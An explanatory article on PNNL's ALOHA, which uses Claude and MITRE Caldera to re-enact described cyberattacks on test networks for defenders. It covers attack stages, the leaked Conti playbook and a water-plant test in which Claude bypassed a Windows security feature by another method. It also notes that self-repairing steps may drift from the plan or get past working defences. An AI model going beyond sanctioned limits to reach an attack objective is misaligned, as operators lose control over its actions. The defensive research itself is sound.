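# ALOHA: Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's AI tool for emulating cyberattacks

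## What ALOHA is and what adversary emulation means

ALOHA, short for Agentic LLMs for Offensive Heuristic Automation, is a research tool from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. It helps defenders who have a written account of a cyberattack find out whether the same attack would work on their own systems. The defender describes the attack in ordinary English, and ALOHA works out the individual steps, runs them against test machines and changes the ones that fail. It uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to devise and revise the steps, and Caldera, open-source software from the American non-profit MITRE, to carry them out. Security professionals call such a re-enactment adversary emulation. The practice is older than ALOHA, which is meant to reduce the manual work involved.

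Loc Truong, a data scientist at PNNL, leads the project with Kristopher Willis, a cybersecurity researcher there. The laboratory's announcement, *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), also credits Dalton Arford, Tim Doster, Phillip Huang, Henry Kvinge, Jeff Morrow and Tim Stavenger. PNNL funded the work through an internal investment called Generative AI for Science, Energy, and Security, and lists ALOHA among that investment's projects as "Harnessing Large Language Models for Assistive Cyber Red Teaming".

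Anthropic did not build ALOHA. According to its *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the company provided access to Claude, while PNNL had the expertise and a more realistic place to test than an AI company could offer. Anthropic learns from the work what its model can do in an attacker's role. Marina Favaro, its national security policy lead, said in PNNL's announcement that the work feeds into the company's safety processes.

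IT Brew's *ALOHA tool uses GenAI to emulate adversaries* reports that Truong received funding in late 2024 and had an early prototype in early 2025. PNNL's publication list for the investment then shows a poster in Richland, Washington, on 19 May 2025, an online talk on 23 July about evaluating such systems automatically, and another talk on 4 August at a Department of Homeland Security research summit. None of the three titles contains the name ALOHA, but Truong is an author of each and the subject is plainly the same. That summer the team ran its best-known test, an attack on a model of a water treatment plant. PNNL estimates that rebuilding the attack took three hours instead of weeks. PNNL announced ALOHA on 8 January 2026, Anthropic published its article the same month, and Truong gave an online talk on 22 January, this time using the name ALOHA. IT Brew's article followed on 6 February,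 describing a demonstration and drawing attention to small IT teams, which Truong expects to find the tool particularly useful.

PNNL's publication list, which has entries up to August 2026, includes no paper on ALOHA, and none appears to have been published elsewhere. Outsiders can therefore check little about the tool. PNNL has not published the instructions that Claude receives, a count of the steps that worked, or a timed comparison with human experts rebuilding the same attack. The public information comes from the announcement, Anthropic's article, and interviews with Truong and Willis. IT Brew's reporter also saw the software run. The code is not public either. Both researchers would like it to be open source, but Willis told SIGNAL Media, for *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, "I'm reluctant to say it will be open source".

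### Adversary emulation and other security tests

Anthropic defines adversary emulation as imitating one specific attacker, or one specific attack on a network, so that defenders can see how well their protection works and strengthen it. The work usually begins with a threat report, an account of a real attack written for other defenders. Defenders can learn from a good report how the attackers got in and what they did next, but not whether their own alarms would have gone off. "To really protect against an attack, you need to replicate it," Truong said in PNNL's announcement.

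Organisations test their security in several other ways, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a furniture wholesaler with 200 computers reads a threat report about a ransomware gang, criminals who encrypt a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. The gang had attacked a similar firm without exploiting any software flaw. A clerk opened the attachment to a forged invoice, which started a small program under the clerk's account. Through that program, the gang listed the machines and accounts on the network, a stage defenders call reconnaissance. It found an administrator's password in a file in a shared folder and used it to move from the clerk's computer to the file server (lateral movement). It then copied the customer records, deleted the backups and began encrypting files on a Saturday night.

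The wholesaler reading the report has three weaknesses it does not know about. One of its remote-access servers lacks a security update. An administrator's password is stored in a shared folder, much as happened in the report. Its monitoring software would record an unusual weekend login to the file server without alerting anyone.

A vulnerability scan is the cheapest check. It uses a program to compare the machines' software versions and settings with a catalogue of known flaws. It would find the outdated remote-access server within hours. It would probably miss the password, which is not a software flaw, and it would reveal nothing about the silent login, because a scan does not imitate what an intruder does after breaking in.

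In a penetration test, people try to prove that they can break in. Testers at the wholesaler would most likely go through the outdated server because it is easy, and the firm would learn that the flaw does lead to its customer records. The testers might also happen to find the password. But their job is to find a way in, so once they have one, they have no particular reason to try the gang's methods. The firm could fix the flaw they used and remain exposed to everything in the threat report.

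A red-team exercise is broader. Akamai's *Red Team Adversary Emulation with Caldera* describes it as a full-scope simulated attack on a company's digital infrastructure, applications, employees and physical security. Here the wholesaler might discover that the receptionist lets strangers into the server room, or that nobody reads alerts on Saturdays. Whether it also learned about the silent login would depend on the route the red team chose. *Incalmo* (2025), a paper on automating such exercises with language models, says defenders want them to show which weaknesses to fix first, test detection rules and provide practice in responding. It adds that they are expensive and require considerable expertise. They are also hard to repeat exactly, partly because staff remember the previous exercise.

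Adversary emulation would carry out the gang's steps, in the order the report gives them, on the wholesaler's systems or on test copies. For each step, the firm would learn whether it worked, whether something blocked it and whether an alert appeared. The search of the shared folder would succeed and expose the password. The login to the file server would also succeed, without triggering an alert. The firm could then remove the password, write a detection rule for the login and run the same attack again to check whether the rule fires. Anthropic's article emphasizes this second run because defenders use it to measure whether a change had any effect. The emulation would miss the outdated server because the gang in the report never touched it, and stopping this gang's attack would be little evidence that the firm could stop another gang's.

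Practitioners do not use these terms consistently. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) groups penetration testing and red teaming as practices in which defenders exploit weaknesses in their own systems. PNNL's *Automated Red Teaming for Cyber-Physical Systems*, which describes a different project at the laboratory, presents red teaming as an assessment that uses adversary emulation, and ALOHA's project title also refers to red teaming. The narrow sense of adversary emulation is still the one to use when judging ALOHA, because a system may be very good at breaking into networks but poor at re-enacting the attack that somebody asked for.

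### Tactics, techniques and procedures

Re-enacting an attack requires a precise way to describe what the attacker did. Most defenders use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that MITRE began in 2013. MITRE first created it for a research project on detecting intruders already inside a Windows network, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The entries come mainly from public reports of real incidents.

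The catalogue describes behaviour at several levels. A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action. A technique is how the attacker achieves it, and many techniques divide into more specific sub-techniques. A procedure is the exact implementation that somebody has seen in a real attack. In the wholesaler's case, the tactic is credential access, which means getting passwords or their equivalents. The technique is to look for credentials that people have left unprotected, and the sub-technique is to look for them in files. The procedure would be the gang's own search from the clerk's account, with the specific tool and search terms it used. Defenders call tactics, techniques and procedures TTPs for short.

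The difference between a technique and a procedure matters for emulation because two procedures can belong to the same technique but leave quite different traces, so a detection rule can catch one and miss the other. A test machine can only run a procedure, but threat reports often name the technique and are vague about the procedure, so a person or a tool has to supply the missing detail.

MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October gives the current size of the catalogue for ordinary office and cloud systems as 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. A separate catalogue for industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves, has 12 tactics and 78 techniques. PNNL's announcement says that a complex attack chain (the ordered steps from first access to final goal) might include 20 different tactics and 100 steps, but the office catalogue has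 fewer than 20 tactics. It had only 14 in January 2026, before MITRE split the tactic of evading defences in two that April. Either PNNL was using "tactics" loosely, perhaps for techniques, or it was counting across both catalogues, which would make sense for an attack that starts in an office network and ends at a pump. The announcement does not specify which, nor does it define a step, which could be a single command or a whole procedure.

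ATT&CK also doesn't specify the order of the steps in an attack. MITRE notes that the tactics have no fixed order and that a single intrusion may not include all of them. The order has to come from the threat report, and other software has to run the steps in that order.

### What Caldera automates

Caldera is MITRE's software for adversary emulation. It has been open source for years, and since 19 December 2025 it has been in the incubator for new projects at the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used open-source programs.

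MITRE's *Learning the terminology* describes Caldera's parts as a central server, where the user prepares a test and follows its progress, and a small program on each test machine. The program contacts the server at intervals, collects instructions, carries them out and sends back the results. MITRE calls this program an agent, but "Caldera client" is a safer name because "agent" has a different meaning in AI.

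The smallest unit of an attack in Caldera is the ability, a single action that implements one ATT&CK technique. Each ability specifies the command to run, the operating systems it works on, any files it needs and code that can read its output. An adversary profile is a collection of abilities that represents what a particular attacker can do. An operation runs a profile against a chosen group of clients, and a component called the planner decides which actions to run and when. One standard planner follows the profile's order, another launches every action at once, and another groups the actions by tactic.

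Caldera can also use information from one action in a later one. If an action on the clerk's computer returns the names of other machines, the server extracts those names and stores them as "facts". A later action, such as a login to another machine, may have a blank for the machine's name. The server fills the blank from its stored facts and holds the action back until it has every fact the action requires. The same profile can therefore lead to different runs on different networks.

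This makes Caldera more flexible than a recording. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), a paper on emulating particular attackers with AI, traces automated emulation back to Caldera and its use of Markov decision processes, a mathematical way of choosing actions whose outcomes are uncertain. According to the paper, later tools such as Atomic Red Team and PurpleSharp covered more techniques, but they run predefined procedures and do not adapt to what the defenders do. Caldera can choose among the abilities that people have written and fill in their blanks, but in the design that MITRE describes, it cannot write a new ability when an old one fails for an unforeseen reason.

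People therefore still do much of the work. Someone has to read the threat report, decide which abilities match it and write any that do not yet exist. PNNL says users must also enter many parameters by hand, particularly if the attackers tailored the attack to one platform, and that repeated runs produce new errors, which usually have to be fixed manually. It also says that programmers may sift through hundreds of tools, and that rebuilding a sophisticated attack can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. PNNL gives no breakdown of these figures, so they are best read as practitioners' experience. There is still some reason to believe them. MITRE (2024) presented Caldera as a way to open adversary emulation to organisations with few resources, yet two years later Willis told IT Brew that a single IT person could not do it without tools like Claude and ALOHA.

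### Language models, agents and scaffolds

ALOHA uses Claude, a language model, for much of this remaining work. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in response to its input. Claude can read a threat report and write a plausible command for each step because its training text included a great deal of computer code and writing about security. On its own, a language model can only produce text, so it cannot log in to a machine or find out whether a command worked.

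A language model becomes an agent when other software carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results, so that it can choose what to do next. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of such systems in cybersecurity, identifies this as the difference between agents and earlier automation. Older security tools largely followed predefined workflows, and people had to update the rules whenever circumstances changed, whereas an agent revises its actions as results come in. In the wholesaler's case, a fixed script that looked for the password under the wrong folder name would report an error and stop, while an agent would read the error, list the folders that exist and search those.

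The code around the model that makes this possible is called the scaffold. It passes instructions to the model, gives it a set of tools and returns their output. PNNL's contribution to ALOHA was a scaffold for Claude. Anthropic says this scaffold turned plain-language requests into complex attack chains, partly by giving the model ready-made tools, which are pieces of code it can call instead of writing every action from scratch. The quality of the scaffold can matter as much as the quality of the model, so any result for ALOHA reflects both its scaffold and the version of Claude used. Both the test in summer 2025 and IT Brew's demonstration used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic no longer counted among its leading models by January 2026.

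Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* (2026) explains how ALOHA's parts divide the work. The analyst describes an attack, real or hypothetical. Claude turns the description into steps a machine can execute, and Caldera runs them against a test network. ALOHA checks whether each step had its intended effect and, if not, adjusts the next action to keep the run going. The analyst can then change the conditions, such as by adding a defensive product, and replay the attack. PNNL says that ALOHA automates "almost the entire process" under human guidance. This includes fixing errors, which used to require a programmer. These fixes can also make the emulation less faithful to the original attack, because ALOHA may get past an obstacle by doing something the attackers never did.

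PNNL says ALOHA generated a million tokens in one test while working through a multi-step attack chain. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of ordinary English. The announcement calls them "outputs", but the count would cover all the text the model wrote, including any plans it discarded and commands that failed, rather than a million separate actions.

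## From a written report to a running attack

### Filling the gaps in a threat report

The work needed to re-enact an attack depends largely on what the threat report leaves out. MITRE's staff wrote emulation plans by hand from public threat reports. According to MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans*, many of these reports cover how the malware works, the first break-in and the channel the attackers used to control infected machines, but few describe how the attackers linked their techniques together or what they typed once they were inside. The staff filled that gap with a sample sequence of steps based on their general red-teaming experience.

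An emulation plan for the hacking group APT3 lists what the group's own tools could do and other ways to produce the same behaviour. A companion manual gives example commands. People running the plan were to keep to the group's known behaviour but had some freedom in how they carried it out.

Even a careful manual emulation contains guesses. The furniture wholesaler's threat report might say that the gang reached the file server with an administrator's password, but not which of several remote-login methods the gang used. Whoever writes the plan has to pick one, and that choice determines how the login appears in the wholesaler's logs.

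The plan also has to cover matters that no threat report can settle. Rapid7, a security company, lists scope, safety boundaries, test steps, success criteria and the points where defenders should expect to detect something. The wholesaler might allow the emulation to encrypt one folder of dummy files and nothing else. It might also decide that the login step counts as a success only if the intruder can open a particular file, and that an alert should appear at that moment. Somebody then collects or writes the commands, tries them on a test machine and fixes the ones that don't work.

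In ALOHA, according to Axios, Claude uses its own knowledge to expand the defender's description into an executable sequence. Claude fills gaps from its training that MITRE's staff filled from experience, which presumably accounts for much of the time saved. But Claude could pick a common method where the gang used an unusual one. The resulting step would run just as well, with no sign that Claude had guessed.

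Microsoft has described a similar use of language models that handles this problem openly. Its system extracts attackers' behaviour from threat reports and matches each item to an ATT&CK entry, one at a time, giving the model reference material for each match. It highlights uncertain matches for people to review and correct, then compares the results with existing detection rules. Microsoft's workflow looks for gaps in detection without running an attack, whereas ALOHA runs one, so a wrong guess in ALOHA has more consequences. No public account of ALOHA mentions a similar flag for steps that Claude had to invent.

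PNNL's example of a complex attack has 100 steps and 20 tactics (apparently using "tactics" more loosely than ATT&CK does). Truong said that one small action might take ALOHA a millisecond and a person several minutes. At five minutes each, 100 steps would take a person a little over eight hours. If a manual rebuild takes weeks, most of that time must go into working out what the steps are and getting them to run.

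### The Conti playbook

Willis gave SIGNAL Media a more specific comparison, based on leaked instructions for using the Conti ransomware. Wizard Spider, a Russia-based criminal group, first used Conti, which later became a service in which the developers supply the software and affiliates break into companies with it. Willis recalled that the affiliates' instructions ran to 30 to 40 pages, and said that a person working through them at the time needed about 20 to 30 days to build all the tactics, techniques and procedures and make sure they would work. Willis said ALOHA "does it in a matter of an hour".

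The Record's *Disgruntled ransomware affiliate leaks the Conti gang's technical manuals* (2021) reports that an affiliate unhappy about low pay leaked an archive containing 37 text files on XSS, a criminal forum. Willis recalled a single book on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Both accounts could be true, since other people could easily have combined the files and reposted them.

If Willis meant eight-hour working days, the manual job took 160 to 240 hours, and ALOHA would be roughly 200 times as fast. Willis's figures come from an interview, not a timed trial. The person's 20 to 30 days included checking that the procedures worked, but Willis did not say whether ALOHA's hour did. Willis also did not describe a particular run, so the hour could be an estimate.

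The playbook is also an unusually easy document to start from. The attackers wrote it as a training manual, so it contains much of what MITRE found missing from ordinary threat reports. Cisco's security research group, Talos, judged it detailed enough for relatively inexperienced people to break into a major company's network. The Record noted that it described basic methods that Conti and other gangs had used for years. The manuals and a full English translation have been public since 2021, so Claude may well have learned from them, or from articles about them, during training. The one-hour Conti result is therefore weak evidence of how quickly ALOHA could emulate a new attack that defenders know only from a vague two-page summary.

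SIGNAL Media adds that ALOHA can cope with an English translation that describes some of the attacks wrongly. Machine translation had produced garbled passages, so Talos had its own linguists translate the entire set. But Willis also mentioned wrong commands in the playbook, which he said defenders can use as a signature of this adversary. If affiliates copied a faulty command from their manual, the same odd failure would appear in several victims' logs.

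A good emulation should correct mistakes made by the translator but keep those made by Conti itself. Repairing every failed command would remove mistakes that defenders could have used to recognise the gang. Willis did not explain how ALOHA distinguishes the two kinds of mistake, and it may be impossible to do so from the translated text alone.

Talos found another difference between the playbook and break-ins its staff had investigated. The playbook's writers told affiliates to switch off Windows' built-in antivirus by hand, which is slow, but in many of the ransomware cases Talos had handled, the attackers used a script. An emulation could therefore follow the playbook exactly and still differ from what a victim would have seen. Defenders preparing for Conti would need to combine the playbook with incident reports, and a person has to decide which source ALOHA should follow where the two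 differ.

### Running the steps in Caldera

Caldera then runs the sequence on the test machines. According to MITRE's documentation, it sends an action to a client only when it has the facts the action needs and the client has the right program to run the command. The client also must not have run the action before, unless the action's author marked it as repeatable.

These checks stop Caldera from sending a Windows command to a Linux machine, for example, but they can't confirm that an action did what the attacker wanted. At the wholesaler, the search for passwords might run without error in an empty folder and find nothing. Caldera would then keep waiting for a password and never start the login to the file server. In a manual exercise, an operator would notice that the operation had stalled, read the output and switch to the right folder.

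ALOHA takes over much of this work by judging each step as it runs. In the wholesaler's case, it would have to recognise an empty result as a failure, even though the command ran correctly.

The details of how ALOHA and Caldera work together are not public. Claude might choose from Caldera's existing abilities, write new ones, or use Caldera only to send commands to the test machines. People have written and tested the existing abilities, but using only those would limit an emulation to what the library contains. New ones could cover anything in a threat report, but would run commands that nobody has tried before. Truong told IT Brew, "Anything that you can describe in English can be simulated", which suggests that ALOHA isn't limited to a fixed library. IT Brew's examples of what it can do include uploading data, installing software and destroying assets. Because untested commands could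 destroy assets, there is good reason to run the rebuilt attack on an offline copy, as PNNL does.

### Recovering from a failed step

In a demonstration watched by IT Brew's reporter, Truong connected ALOHA to a test computer and asked in plain English for the IP address of a machine running the Linux operating system. An IP address is the number that identifies a machine on a network, and intruders collect these addresses to learn what they can reach. ALOHA's first attempt failed, but it then tried a different command, normally used to show a machine's name, and got the address.

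An experienced administrator would have done the same within seconds, but a script with one fixed command would have failed. The demonstration shows that ALOHA can notice a failure and find an alternative without help. The case was easy because it involved one harmless step and a result anybody could check at a glance.

In ATT&CK's terms, the second attempt was arguably the same technique with a different procedure, since the purpose was still to learn the machine's network settings, though IT Brew calls it a different technique. Even this simple change of procedure could affect whether a detection rule fires. ALOHA made a more substantial substitution during the water treatment plant test, when Claude replaced a failed tool with another known method.

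Recovery matters because small failure rates add up over a long chain. Suppose an attack has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and each works 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole chain finishes is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so almost two runs in three would stop before the end.

Now suppose the tool detects every failure and repairs a share *r* of them. If a step works at first with probability *p*, it works in the end with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. Raising that probability to the power of 100 gives the chance of finishing. The table applies this formula to invented rates, not measurements of ALOHA.

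| Steps that work at first | Failures the tool repairs | Steps that work in the end | Runs that finish all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 99% | 37% |
| 99% | Half | 99.5% | 61% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 90% | None | 90% | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 37% |

A tool that gets one step in ten wrong would almost never finish such a chain unaided. If it could repair 90% of its failures, it would do as well as a tool that got one step in a hundred wrong and could repair nothing, so recovering from errors matters about as much as writing good commands in the first place. Recovery also affects how much attention a run needs. Even when 99% of steps work at first, a 100-step run will have one failure on average, and ten replays will have about ten. Without automatic repair, a person has to be available for each of them, which fits PNNL's complaint that repeated runs keep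 requiring manual fixes.

Real attacks do not meet the assumptions exactly. Some steps are optional, such as searching a second folder after the first has yielded a password. Failures also tend to have common causes. If the test network lacks a server that ten steps depend on, all ten will fail. Because failures cluster, more runs finish without any than the formula predicts, but retries are also less useful, since the server is still missing on each new attempt. PNNL has not published ALOHA's success rate for single steps or its rate of recovery, so outsiders cannot put its actual figures into the formula.

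A more serious difficulty is that a failed step is sometimes the result the defender wanted. Suppose the wholesaler has removed the administrator's password from the shared folder and runs the attack again. The search finds nothing, so the repair has worked. If ALOHA treats the empty result as an obstacle, gets a password another way and copies the customer records, the attack will still succeed. The run would show that the gang's route is closed and that a similar one is open, but the firm needs to see these results separately, or it may conclude that removing the password achieved nothing.

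PNNL says that ALOHA fixes its own errors and that the rebuilt attack shows whether new protections work. For both to be true, ALOHA or the person reading its results must be able to tell whether a command failed because it was badly written or because a defence blocked it. That can be difficult even for a specialist, since a security product may block a command without giving a reason. The announcement doesn't describe how ALOHA tells the difference.

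### Changing the defences and running the attack again

Organisations that do this work by hand usually build up to it gradually. *Maturing Threat Informed Adversary Emulation with ATT&CK*, a 2025 slide deck from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, advises beginners to test single techniques first and improve detection or prevention where necessary. They can then automate the testing and retesting with one of the recommended tools, such as Caldera. After that, they combine techniques into a whole attack and run it together with the defending team. ALOHA would let a team begin with the whole attack, but a team with no experience of the earlier stages may find the results harder to interpret.

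PNNL describes what follows as a back-and-forth in which ALOHA attacks, the target responds and the defenders strengthen their protection before the next attack. To see what happened during a run, defenders can compare the monitoring software's records with ALOHA's activity log, which lists the tools it used and the commands it ran, according to IT Brew. For the wholesaler, the log would show a login to the file server at a certain minute, and the monitoring software would have an entry for that minute but no alert. The firm would then know which event its new rule has to detect.

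Defenders could also check the log for substitutions. In the demonstration, it would have listed the command that failed and the one that replaced it. IT Brew mentions only tools and commands in describing the log, so it is unclear whether it also records why Claude chose them or marks the steps that depart from the threat report. Without such marks, a defender would have to compare 100 or more steps with the report by hand, losing some of the time ALOHA had saved.

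Truong told IT Brew in an email after the demonstration in early 2026 that the latest version also suggests defences. PNNL has not published any examples of these suggestions or tests of whether they work. Specific suggestions, such as removing the password from the shared folder and alerting on administrator logins at weekends, would help the wholesaler more than vague advice to use strong passwords.

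ALOHA appears to supply a realistic attack, while a separate security product writes the detection rules. Willis said that ALOHA "hooks into" a team's defensive tools, and Truong said that those tools can generate rules to detect the attack. A rule based on a single run can easily be too narrow, for instance if it matches only one exact command. It can also be too broad. A rule that flags every weekend login to the file server would catch the gang, but also the bookkeeper who comes in on Saturdays at the end of the tax year. Someone who knows the firm's normal activity still has to test the rule before relying on it.

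Repeating an attack is harder with a language model than with a fixed script, because the model may respond to the same request with different commands on different days. MITRE's *CALDERA* (2017), an early presentation of the software, made repeatability one of its three requirements for good emulation. If ALOHA logs in to the wholesaler's file server by a different method on the second run and the new rule raises no alert, the firm cannot tell whether the rule is faulty or covers only the first method.

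The remedy is to save the commands from the first run and replay them unchanged, altering only the defences. Once the rule catches the original login, it becomes useful to vary the attack deliberately. MITRE Engenuity, a foundation that MITRE set up, tests products with different procedures for the same technique to find out how deep their coverage goes. Claude should be good at producing such variants. Caldera can already store and rerun a fixed profile, so ALOHA could in principle offer both types of run. Axios does not say whether a replay in ALOHA repeats the saved commands or asks Claude for new ones.

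The PNNL team wants to apply the same cycle to software updates. Willis told Axios that this work builds on findings from a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held at the hacker convention DEF CON. ALOHA would start with a proof of vulnerability, which is evidence that a program contains a flaw, and develop it into a proof of concept, a working demonstration of what an attacker could do with the flaw. The team could then install the vendor's update and run the demonstration again. Truong told SIGNAL Media that the testing would also include looking for ways around the update that its makers had not considered. Willis said ALOHA might also write the repair itself. Both researchers were describing plans, and PNNL has not published results.

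### The user's work and the undisclosed parts

PNNL says ALOHA automates almost the entire process under human guidance, which describes the whole workflow more accurately than Truong's phrase "click and go". A person still has to choose a relevant attack, describe it and specify the target, then interpret the results, change the defences and judge when they are good enough. None of the public accounts explains how a user would give ALOHA the safety boundaries and success criteria that a written plan normally contains. The wholesaler could presumably write "encrypt only the dummy folder" in its request, but it is not publicly known whether anything would enforce that limit if Claude did not follow it.

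Building the test system also takes work. PNNL's estimate of weeks for a manual rebuild covers both the attack and "the overall attack environment", meaning the machines, accounts and software that the attack needs. The descriptions of ALOHA cover only the attack, and its reported speed does not include building a test network. A firm without one would have to build it first, with copies of its file server and monitoring software. PNNL's researchers also had to prepare Claude's tools in advance.

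PNNL has not disclosed several other parts of ALOHA, each of which could explain a good or bad result. Without the prompts, outsiders cannot see how strongly PNNL tells Claude to keep to the attacker's original method when a step fails. PNNL has not listed the ready-made tools, so it is hard to tell how much of an attack Claude devises and how much the researchers had already programmed. It also has not explained whether Claude writes out all 100 steps at the start and revises them when necessary, or decides on each step only after seeing the result of the last. A full plan is easier for a person to check against the threat report before anything runs, while deciding step by step makes it easier for Claude to adapt but also to drift from the report.

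The most important omission may be how ALOHA judges whether a step has succeeded. A fixed check, such as whether a particular file has arrived on another machine, is reliable, but somebody has to write one for every type of step. Claude could instead judge the output itself, which would work for any step, but it might mistake a failure for a success. One early mistake can invalidate the steps that follow. If ALOHA accepted an expired password as valid, for example, the login to the file server would fail, and the wholesaler might credit its defences with stopping an attack that had never properly reached them.

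## The water treatment plant test

The best public evidence of ALOHA's speed comes from a test in summer 2025, when the PNNL team used it to attack a working scale model of a water treatment plant. The model is part of the Control Environment Laboratory Resource (CELR), a group of test sites belonging to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps protect essential services from attack.

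### A plant that can safely fail

Operators of waterworks and power stations can rarely practise against an attack on their own equipment because it is "always on", according to PNNL's *Control Environment Laboratory Resource* (CELR). CELR offers them physical models to practise on instead. CISA's *Control Environment Laboratory Resource* lists ten models, which are open to government bodies, infrastructure companies and universities. Idaho National Laboratory hosts five, including a chemical plant and two electricity substations. PNNL hosts a hydroelectric dam, a railway line, a seaport, a wastewater plant and the water treatment plant.

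The water treatment model has real pumps, valves, tanks and sensors, with a small reservoir at one end and a distribution tower at the other. PNNL simulates some of the treatment, using air in place of ozone and LEDs in place of ultraviolet lamps. The programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that operate the equipment, are fully functional, and an intruder can attack them. If an attack reaches the controllers, a tank may overflow, the water may get the wrong treatment, or the operators may lose track of what the plant is doing.

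PNNL's engineers also connect the plant's controls to a model of a company's office network, which lets them test ALOHA on attacks that begin at an office computer and end at a pump. They can set up the network in the same state for each run, which they need to do to compare runs. They have checked their models with industry partners.

People normally write the attacks used at CELR. For a typical training exercise, PNNL invents a company with an organisational chart and a network of real computers (PNNL, 2024). An outside group, such as a security team from Johns Hopkins University, scripts a sequence of attacks. One team carries out the script while the trainees try to work out what is happening. In one exercise, the trainees logged on to find a ransom demand. As the attackers get further, water levels may rise or fall, and the green lights that represent ultraviolet treatment may flicker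 or go out. Thomas Edgar, who leads CELR at PNNL, said the team defines in advance a number of failures that a successful attack can cause. ALOHA would do much of the work of preparing and running such a script.

### What took three hours

The ALOHA team's attack had more than 100 steps. ALOHA ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Every account gives the time as three hours, but they differ on what was finished by then.

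Sources differ on what took three hours. PNNL says it was "defending against" the attack. Taken literally, that would include rebuilding the attack, running it, improving the plant's protection and perhaps running the attack again. Anthropic says it was reconstructing the attack, which leaves out the improvements. SIGNAL Media says ALOHA completed attack sequences of more than 100 steps in that time, which could refer just to running them.

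Anthropic's version is probably the most accurate. Truong and Willis gave the company data for its article, which compares two times for the same task, three hours and several weeks to reconstruct the attack. PNNL's announcement compares three hours of defending with weeks of reconstruction, which are different tasks. SIGNAL Media's reporter had interviewed both researchers but drew on PNNL's announcement for part of the same passage, so the wording may be a loose paraphrase. PNNL's announcement also opens by promising "minutes instead of weeks", which doesn't match its own figure of three hours for the plant.

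Each version calls for a different human comparison. ALOHA completed more than 100 steps in three hours, an average of less than 1 minute 48 seconds per step. A person with a finished script who needed five minutes a step would take a little over eight hours. If the three hours covered only running the attack, ALOHA was about three times as fast as that person, which is useful but doesn't save weeks.

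"Multiple weeks" of manual work means at least two working weeks, or 80 hours. At that minimum, running the steps would take about eight hours and rebuilding the attack would take the other 72. To save weeks, ALOHA must have done most of the rebuilding too, which would make it about 27 times as fast as the person.

The figure of weeks is PNNL's estimate, however, and nobody appears to have timed a human team rebuilding the same attack on the same plant. PNNL says only that it would "typically" have taken "most systems" weeks. Truong told SIGNAL Media that a team of experts might need a few weeks to months for a common kind of ransomware attack. Such estimates can easily include meetings, waiting for equipment and other delays that a three-hour test would not have. They may also include building the test network, whereas ALOHA had a plant and an office network ready for it.

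ALOHA would still look fast if the estimate were badly wrong. An expert who needed three eight-hour days to rebuild the attack would take eight times as long as ALOHA did. The bigger uncertainty is how much work PNNL's researchers did before the three hours began. They had written tools for Claude, and Truong mentioned a file that the team had "crafted ahead of time" for one step. PNNL can reuse general tools for many attacks, but a fair timing would include the work of making anything specifically for this one.

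Truong said that a small action might take ALOHA a millisecond, and at that rate 100 of them would take a tenth of a second. Nearly all of the test's three hours must therefore have gone on other things, such as Claude deciding what to do and writing it out, programs finishing their work on the test machines, and retries of failed steps. This may have been the PNNL test that generated a million tokens. If it was, Claude averaged about 93 tokens a second, or roughly 10,000 for each step, and would have been writing almost continuously. A faster model could then shorten the job considerably.

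### The tool that failed

Only one step of the test is public in any detail. The attack gave an ordinary user the powers of a privileged one, and at one point ALOHA had to get past a security feature on a Windows computer. PNNL's researchers had built a tool for this, but according to Anthropic it was unreliable. During one run, Claude received a report that the tool had failed, chose a different method that was already publicly known, and got past the feature.

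Truong told SIGNAL Media about what seems to be the same event, saying that the step failed because it required a file from elsewhere on the network and the connection broke before the file arrived. ALOHA, which retries failed steps automatically, went back to the written description of the attack and found a way to continue without the file. Truong said this departed from the team's original plan, "but the objective was reached".

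The two accounts could describe the same failure if the researchers' tool depended on the missing file. They could also describe separate failures, since Anthropic says the tool "sometimes failed" and doesn't mention a broken connection. In either case, Claude had to recognise what the failed step was for and know another way of doing it.

Anthropic calls this "notable resourcefulness", which is fair, although Claude chose an existing method rather than inventing one. It is also a single episode, chosen by people who were pleased with it, and a count of all the failures and how each one ended would be more informative. The substitution may also have made the emulation less faithful to the original attack, so Claude's success did not necessarily help the defender.

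### Results that PNNL has not published

PNNL says that the researchers used ALOHA to "bolster the defenses" of the plant, but it has not said which protections were switched on, which steps they blocked or detected, what the team changed, or how the same attack fared afterwards. The test would be strong evidence that ALOHA helps defenders if, for example, the plant's monitoring software had raised an alert for 20 of the 100 steps at first and for 60 after the researchers changed some settings. If the network had no monitoring, the test would show only that Claude could run a long series of commands on unprotected machines. PNNL's public description is consistent with either case.

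It also has not published the number of runs or how many of them failed. There were at least two, since Anthropic says the tool failed in "one of the runs". The three hours could be the average time, the time of the fastest run or the time of the only run that finished. If only one run in three had finished and each run had lasted three hours, a successful emulation would have taken nine hours. That would still be quick, but someone would have had to notice the failures and start again.

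PNNL has not identified the attack either, or said whether it affected the water. CELR makes physical effects easy to see, but none of the accounts mentions an overflowing tank or a light going out. The only step they describe took place on a Windows computer, and plants use those in control rooms as well as offices. Claude may have gone on to manipulate the controllers, but the published evidence concerns ordinary computing, for which language models have far more training material than for industrial control.

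### Measurements from the AI Security Institute

More complete figures exist for language models attacking other test networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are closed networks for practising or measuring attacks. Experts planted a chain of weaknesses in each of its early ranges, and according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the attack starts after the intruder has gained access to the network.

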